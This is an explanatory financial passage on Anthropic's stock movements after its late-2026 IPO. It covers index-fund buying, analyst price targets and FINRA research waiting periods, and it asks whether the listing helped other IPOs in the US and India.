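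Much of Anthropic's gain was probably part of a general recovery in AI stocks. In the week to December 2, Anthropic rose 34%, CoreWeave 23% and Nebius 18%, Moadel reports. The comparison is rough because CoreWeave and Nebius are volatile and in a different business from Anthropic.

Index funds may account for some of the rise. MSCI, whose indexes many funds copy, planned to add Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on November 30. Intropic, a firm that analyzes such changes, estimated that index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered in the IPO by the end of the year. That would be nearly 340 million shares, or about three days of trading at the December 3 volume. Their buying could have helped raise the price on November 30, but the price rose another 12% over the next three days. Some investors may have been buying in anticipation of Anthropic joining the Nasdaq 100. Nasdaq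 was due to announce the index's new members on December 11 and had not said whether Anthropic would be one of them.

Another explanation is that investors expected Anthropic to announce a way to break a form of post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) attributes this explanation to a New York Post report. On November 30, four papers appeared with results that an internal Claude research model had discovered about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of this encryption. The internet company Cloudflare said the results were theoretical and did not affect systems in use.

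Investors were clearly thinking about encryption on December 3. The day before, eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, had called for faster adoption of post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks each rose about 17%, while the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fell 8.5%. Anthropic's 7.1% gain added more than $100 billion to its value. Mathematical papers don't earn nearly that much, so investors who bought because of them were presumably betting that Anthropic's models were ahead of its competitors'.

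Amodei's new proposal for federal AI law is a less likely cause of the big gains, although EconoTimes noted that one of them coincided with it. Amodei wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train the next ones. That delay would normally lower the revenue investors expect, unless they think it would hold back competitors more than Anthropic.

In their first two weeks, Anthropic's shares fell while other AI stocks rallied, then rose much faster than those stocks did. These moves only weakly support Reuters' description of Anthropic as a stand-in for the whole AI industry, or the view of CNBC's Jim Cramer that it was a more important guide to the market than Nvidia.

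### What the analysts recommended

On December 2, 14 of the 17 analysts who covered Anthropic recommended buying the stock and three recommended holding it, according to Moadel. Their average price target was $131.09, which was 19% above the price that afternoon but less than 10% above the December 3 close.

By November 24, six days after Anthropic set its IPO price, Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush had published positive reports on the company, with price targets of up to $150. Probably none of the three helped sell the shares, because FINRA, which regulates US brokers, makes banks that sell an IPO wait at least 10 days after it before publishing research on it. FINRA requires the wait because analysts at those banks have a conflict of interest, since a negative report could lose the bank business with the company.

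On November 30, Ives published a year-end target of $120, which Anthropic's shares passed three days later. The 10 days had ended when he published, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to his firm, Yorkville Ives & Co. Many banks customarily wait 25 days, in this case until December 13, so the average target on December 2 may leave out analysts at some of the banks that knew the company best and had the most reason to praise it.

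### Did Anthropic's IPO help other companies?

Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital told Chittum in October that a successful Anthropic IPO would be "a huge win for the rest of the market". He thought the benefit could last because the deal was so large, and he expected investors to put their profits into later IPOs.

When the shares dropped below $83, the opposite seemed possible. TechCrunch warned that a long slump could lower the valuations of private AI companies and hurt their chances of going public. But the slump lasted only a few days, and IPO buyers who held on soon had a large profit on paper:

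($119.68 − $83) × 1.127 billion = $41.3 billion

That would pay for almost 20 IPOs of the size Oura had planned. But many of the same funds had lost money on other stocks since October. On November 30, the S&P 500 was still about 8% below its record, a loss of several trillion dollars for shareholders. A fund manager who has made money on Anthropic but lost it on everything else may not be ready to take another risk.

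Kennedy's forecast also started from a very low base. Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market* reports that nine companies went public in October, seven of them in biopharma. The first three IPOs planned for November were all in health care. Investors were evidently still buying some new shares, so even a few technology IPOs would be a noticeable change.

Nscale's decision to wait until 2027 is only weak evidence against Kennedy's view. Before Anthropic's IPO, Nscale's executives were already reportedly considering a delay. Anthropic is one of Nscale's customers, but its good debut did not build or pay for Nscale's data centers. Shares of CoreWeave, the listed company most comparable to Nscale, fell 12% on December 4.

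In October, Switch still hoped to list in 2026, but it had filed only confidentially. To list that year on a normal schedule, it would have had to publish its prospectus by about the end of November, because a company cannot begin its roadshow until 15 days after publication. Publishing on December 4, for example, would have delayed the roadshow until at least December 19, the Saturday before Christmas week.

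OpenAI was still planning to go public in the first half of 2027. According to Stan, Altman told Semafor in the week of Anthropic's debut that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Anthropic's order book supports that claim better than OpenAI's private round, which was short of money at the time.

India had a much busier calendar. Moneycontrol's *IPO Rain in Dec 2026* (2026) reports that about 30 companies were preparing IPOs for December, after only four on the main exchanges in November. They included Atomberg Technologies, which makes household appliances, and Oravel Stays, the company behind the hotel-booking service Oyo. Their plans show that the trouble in the US was not worldwide. But they offer little evidence about whether Anthropic's debut helped other IPOs, because these companies had been preparing to list long before it and Indian investors supply much of the money.

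It is too early to judge Kennedy's forecast for 2027. Anthropic's shares first closed above $100 on November 30. Even if a company with a finished draft had decided that day to go public, the 15-day wait and about a week of marketing would keep it from setting a price before about December 22, when few investors are working. The first companies to go public in response to Anthropic's success will probably list in January or later.

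Even a busy January would not prove Kennedy right. Some companies had reportedly stayed away in the fall to avoid competing with Anthropic for investors' money, and they would return after its IPO whether or not investors had profited from it. Lower bond yields or a recovery in AI stocks could also bring companies back. Kennedy's explanation would be more convincing if the main buyers of the next technology IPOs were funds that had made money on Anthropic.
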